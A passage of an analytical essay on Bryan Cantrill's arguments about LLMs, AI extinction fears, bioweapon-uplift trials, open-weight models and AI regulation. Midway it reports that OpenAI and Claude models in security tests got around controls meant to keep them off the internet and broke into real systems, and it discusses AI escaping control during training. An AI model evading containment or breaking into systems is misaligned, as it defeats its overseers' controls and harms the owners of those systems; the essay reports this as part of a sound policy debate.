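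Oxide therefore allows some uses freely and restricts others. It considers LLMs superb at reading long technical documents and good at editing, but tells staff not to use them to write anything public or personal. It calls them "amazingly good at writing code", especially experimental or throwaway code, but asks for more care the closer the code is to what Oxide ships. Engineers must review generated code themselves before asking a colleague to look at it. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Using LLMs at Oxide* (2025) thought that a company with junior engineers would need to add advice for them, since Oxide hires only senior ones.

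Oxide is less enthusiastic about using LLMs for debugging. It says that asking one about a difficult bug does little harm but may not help much. But it mentions that LLMs have debugged faults in I2C, a simple connection that chips on a board use to exchange messages, from a screenshot of an oscilloscope trace. This is much the same kind of work as finding the missing packet that kept Oxide's processor in reset, although a person had to attach the probe and take the screenshot.

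Similarly, in *Engineering Rigor in the LLM Age*, an episode of the podcast Oxide and Friends, Cantrill and Leventhal discussed with two guests how careful use of LLMs can make systems more robust. In April 2026, however, Cantrill identified laziness as another human quality that he thinks LLMs lack. *The peril of laziness lost* (Cantrill, 2026) starts from a joke by Larry Wall, creator of the Perl programming language, that laziness is one of a programmer's great virtues. Lazy programmers think hard about a simple design now to save themselves work later. An LLM has no time of its own to save, so it keeps adding code.

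Cantrill's example is the investor Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with LLMs. All of DTrace is about 60,000 lines. When another engineer examined Tan's program, he found several sets of testing tools, a stray text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. Cantrill says these faults are all fixable, and his main worry is that systems will grow larger without getting better.

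Keles, who admired the essay, pointed out that people can supply the missing pressure from outside, such as with a command that Anthropic added to make its coding tool simplify what it has written. An LLM's work also costs money, as Sumner's $165,000 bill shows, though the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested took too little account of their spending. This criticism is also milder than the one Cantrill made in 2023. If software from an unsupervised LLM will be bloated and hard to maintain, that implies the LLM can write it, and a weapon would not have to be elegant to work.

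In the o11ycast interview, also from 2026, Cantrill said he had told everyone at Oxide to use LLMs enough to learn where they work and where they don't. He recommended them as tutors for people who want to understand an operating system, and compared their effect to open-source software's, which made programs much cheaper to develop. One of the hosts, Charity Majors, expects software to be AI's most successful use because people designed it so that they could reason about it, whereas "biology is not bits". Cantrill agreed with her about software.

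So he now rates LLMs' abilities much more highly, at least for code. He has not withdrawn the claim that they cannot engineer on their own, and he repeated his daughter's remark about arms and legs in the interview. Both the guidance and the laziness essay describe LLMs as "but a tool". Treating them that way is a sound rule at Oxide, because it makes a named engineer responsible for everything the company ships. But the rule is about how people should use LLMs, and somebody else could use one without following it.

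Cantrill also told o11ycast that he had once predicted talk of p(doom) would die out, and that he thought it more or less had. But by September, he was writing *The contagion of fear*.

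## Who must prove what, and what should be regulated

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, and said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the work fake. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators.

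Cantrill published *The contagion of fear* five days after the resignation. He writes that Coxon claimed, and Hubinger then agreed, that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans in the next decade. He adds that this would give a newborn a greater than one-in-ten chance of being killed by AI before middle school.

The number comes from Hubinger, who wrote the day after Coxon resigned that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios and The Next Web both credit the figure to him. Coxon wrote, in a post quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI's potential* (2026), that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave an earlier date and no probability, and was describing what insiders believe. Hubinger's reply is good evidence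 that Coxon described that belief correctly, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

### A false alarm in the computer lab

Cantrill opens his essay by confessing to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends were sneering at how little other people understood computers. They went next door to a lab full of humanities students writing term papers and announced that a virus was spreading and everyone had to eject their floppy disks. People screamed, yanked out cables and switched off their machines. It was the week before finals, and some of them lost their work. When the friends explained that it was a prank, some students were furious and others did not believe them. Cantrill had to write letters of apology.

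Cantrill concludes from this that experts should show restraint when they voice fears to the public. People cannot understand every technology they depend on, so they have to trust those who do, and fear spreads much more easily than any later evidence. Eventually the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence itself.

The story shows how hard a false alarm is to take back. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Hubinger appear to believe what they say. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but still describes Coxon as sincere and well-intentioned in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). An expert who believes the danger is above 10% would also abuse the public's trust by keeping quiet. Axios compares the warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff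 that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This would frighten the passengers, but most would still want to know.

Cantrill's argument about the growing number of frightened experts is stronger. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference between their audiences and Coxon's partly to public anger about data centers and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for either side.

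### Small probabilities of very large losses

Cantrill cites Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. He complains that Coxon cited "hacking critical infrastructure" and "extinction-level bioweapons" without saying how either would kill everyone. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted by Fortune (2026), also accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", but she wanted proof of negligence inside the companies.

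Cantrill doesn't accept the experts' probabilities as evidence either. On the Oxide and Friends podcast in 2023, he cited a survey in which, as he remembered it, half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity. He said people conclude from this that the true chance must be at least 1%, and that the survey doesn't show this. He is right that such a survey measures opinion. No one has a record of similar events from which to calculate a rate.

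However, Sagan's rule is about what to believe, and governments often have to act before they know what to believe. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. Someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high could still want strong precautions. Nobody can wait for conclusive proof that AI can kill everyone, because only extinction would provide it.

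Cantrill can fairly reply that this arithmetic would justify precautions against any disaster to which someone assigned a probability. The argument needs some reason to think the chance is nearer to 1% than to one in a billion, such as an account of how the disaster would happen. The evidence needed also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Requiring a company to test its model for dangerous behavior takes much less evidence to justify than banning AI training worldwide.

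There is evidence about some of the steps. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the AI start-up Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic first blamed mainly its own operations, but in September also blamed the models' recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that these had generally been security incidents and suggested starting with better security practice.

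These break-ins count against Cantrill's claim that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people permit. But the models only broke into computers, and none of the incidents shows that an AI could kill anyone, let alone cause human extinction.

Cantrill also objects that Coxon is not an expert on critical infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. Cantrill is not an expert on these subjects either, yet he tells frightened readers that their "incredulity is warranted". People don't need to be biologists to ask for evidence, but someone who tells the public it can safely disbelieve a biological threat is making a claim about biology.

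### What the bioweapon trials found

In July 2026, when Willison was a guest on the podcast, Cantrill asked for a biologist to address that question: "can we please have a biologist weigh in on this?" Willison quotes Cantrill as saying the bioweapon claim bothers him because it "leaves so much to the imagination that we insert with fear".

Cantrill also draws on history. At Monktoberfest he recommended *Biohazard*, a book about the Soviet Union's bioweapons program, to anyone who thought a computer program could easily make a new weapon. Soviet research on the Marburg virus also came up in the July episode, according to Willison (2026). The history supports Cantrill's point that such weapons are hard to make, since it took a state with secret facilities. But the Soviet Union did make them. A Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity recounts that one of those facilities accidentally released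 anthrax spores in 1979 and killed 66 people, which was terrible but nowhere near extinction.

Specialists had been assessing the risk for some time, and their views had changed. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere, who concluded that current LLMs did "not pose an immediate risk". By April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards and reported a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon by a factor of 2.53. *How to solve AI biosecurity* does not give the number of participants. The tasks were written, so the trial measured planning and not laboratory skill.

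The best test of laboratory skill found much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use LLMs while the rest had only the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not meaningful. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those gaps.

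This strongly supports one of Cantrill's main points, that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it with your hands. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025. The trial also provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help. Neither trial tested the claim Cantrill disputes, that someone could make a weapon capable of killing everybody.

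### Models that nobody can recall

The July episode was mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just shown that such models could compete with the best proprietary systems. That same week, many leading figures in AI signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compares these models to the open-source software most of the internet runs on.

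Bioweapons matter more with open-weight models because a company cannot withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that sufficiently capable open-weight models would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. It attributes 30 million deaths to Covid, so a 0.1% increase means an expected 30,000 deaths a year. One reader asked where the 0.1% came from and thought it was too low.

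Cantrill asks the same question about p(doom), and it is just as fair here. But a risk of this size could justify restrictions even if extinction were impossible, so rejecting the extinction claim doesn't settle what to do about open weights. Willison's notes on the July episode record Cantrill's doubts about bioweapons but no view on whether governments should restrict these models. Cantrill and Willison had also discussed open models on the podcast in January 2024, in response to an op-ed that called for regulating them as "uniquely dangerous". In *Open Source LLMs with Simon Willison*, Willison calls the op-ed "very poorly considered" but does not report what Cantrill thought of it.

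### Why Cantrill opposes a pause

At Monktoberfest, Cantrill called a pause on AI development "brazenly authoritarian" and said it has to be, because somebody would have to restrict what other people's computer programs may do, which many regard as a violation of natural rights. He considers talk of such restrictions "one step away from violence", and he thought the calls to bomb data centers showed that some people had already taken that step.

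All regulation ultimately relies on force, including the controls on bioweapons research that Cantrill supports. His objection therefore depends on AI development being more like writing than like handling anthrax. That is plausible for a programmer with a laptop, but less so for the largest AI models, because training one takes a data center that few companies can afford. A government could restrict those companies without policing anyone's laptop. But an indefinite worldwide ban would be harder to confine to those companies, because computing keeps getting cheaper and more people would be able to break the ban every year.

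Cantrill wants governments to pay attention to what he calls the mundane risks, such as racism and economic dislocation. He sees AI as a "force multiplier" on existing problems. His example on the podcast was a bank that lets an LLM turn down a loan application and cannot tell the applicant why. Leventhal added that the explanations a model generates sometimes contradict its decision. He also brought up the enormous amount of energy the models use.

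Cantrill argues that fear of extinction lets people ignore all this. The public's reaction in 2026 gives him little support, because people seem to have worried about their bills and about extinction at once. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from around the time of Coxon's post in which 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. He thinks the existing anger over data centers made people readier to listen to Coxon.

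### IBM's punch cards

In November 2023 Cantrill set out his views on regulation more fully in *What punch cards teach us about AI risk*. The essay draws on Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust*, about IBM machines that sorted and counted records for Nazi Germany. IBM rented out the machines and was the only maker of their cards, which had to be scrapped after one calculation. Cantrill stresses Black's statement that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but he also accepts Black's argument that the Nazis relied on its equipment at every stage.

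Cantrill blames Thomas J. Watson, IBM's chief executive, who he says cared about profit above everything else. In September 1939, after the invasion of Poland, IBM's German subsidiary wanted some advanced machines that belonged to the Austrian subsidiary. Watson held out, but only because he wanted full ownership of the German company instead of 90%. He eventually gave way, and the machines went to the German war effort.

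In his essay, Cantrill concludes that people should have stopped IBM from supplying the Nazis but should not have stopped the development of tabulating machines in the 1920s. He applies the same reasoning to radio in Rwanda, which he thinks the United Nations should have knocked out during the genocide, and to Facebook, which ignored growing violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. He believes that banning certain kinds of computer program would wrongly treat a human problem as a technical one.

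Cantrill is equally critical of effective accelerationism, which he regards as a reaction to the absurdity of the proposed bans. He compares its supporters to drivers who modify their trucks to blow black smoke, because they refuse to consider that technology could do any harm. He cites IBM as an example of where an absolute commitment to profitable technology leads. He had made the same complaint about Andreessen's dismissal of AI ethics, and told the Monktoberfest audience that if people like himself did not stand up for humanity, that would be left to Andreessen.

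Cantrill wants governments to enforce the laws they already have. He writes that nobody may obtain fissile material or make a bioweapon, whether or not ChatGPT told them to. He also thinks Uber was wrong to put self-driving cars on the street illegally, and that people who say so believe in the rule of law and are not enemies of progress.

But his own example shows how enforcement can fail. In 1943 Harold Carter, an investigator at the US Treasury, had plenty of evidence that IBM was breaking the law against trading with the enemy, but Watson had supported the Allied war effort so thoroughly that nobody could prosecute him. A government that sees its AI companies as essential to national security might be just as reluctant to prosecute them. The comparison also holds only if a person is always in charge of the machine, but those who fear extinction worry about a system that has escaped human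 control.

### Rules for training and testing

Most of the laws Cantrill mentions apply when somebody handles a dangerous material or puts a product into use. The Hugging Face break-in happened earlier, while OpenAI was still testing its models. American law prohibits breaking into computers, but legislators wrote that prohibition with human intruders in mind. It applies only after the damage is done and does not require a company to show in advance that its next training run or test is safe.

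Governments have some power over finished models. In June 2026, the White House used national security authority to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, The Next Web reports. This supports Cantrill's view that existing law can do more than people assume. But the government acted after Anthropic had trained the models, and similar action would come too late if an AI escaped during training or testing.

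Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed rules for this earlier stage in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require the leading AI companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. Under his plan, the government could block a risky training run, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

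The punch-card essay does not discuss regulatory capture or the executive order on AI that President Biden signed at the end of October 2023. Cantrill's objection to prohibiting programs would apply to the power to block a training run, but not obviously to risk assessments or outside testing, which let companies build what they like as long as somebody checks it. At Monktoberfest he had told people who still feared extinction that society should "enforce and expand" the regulation it already has. He did not say whether the expansion should cover the training of AI models.
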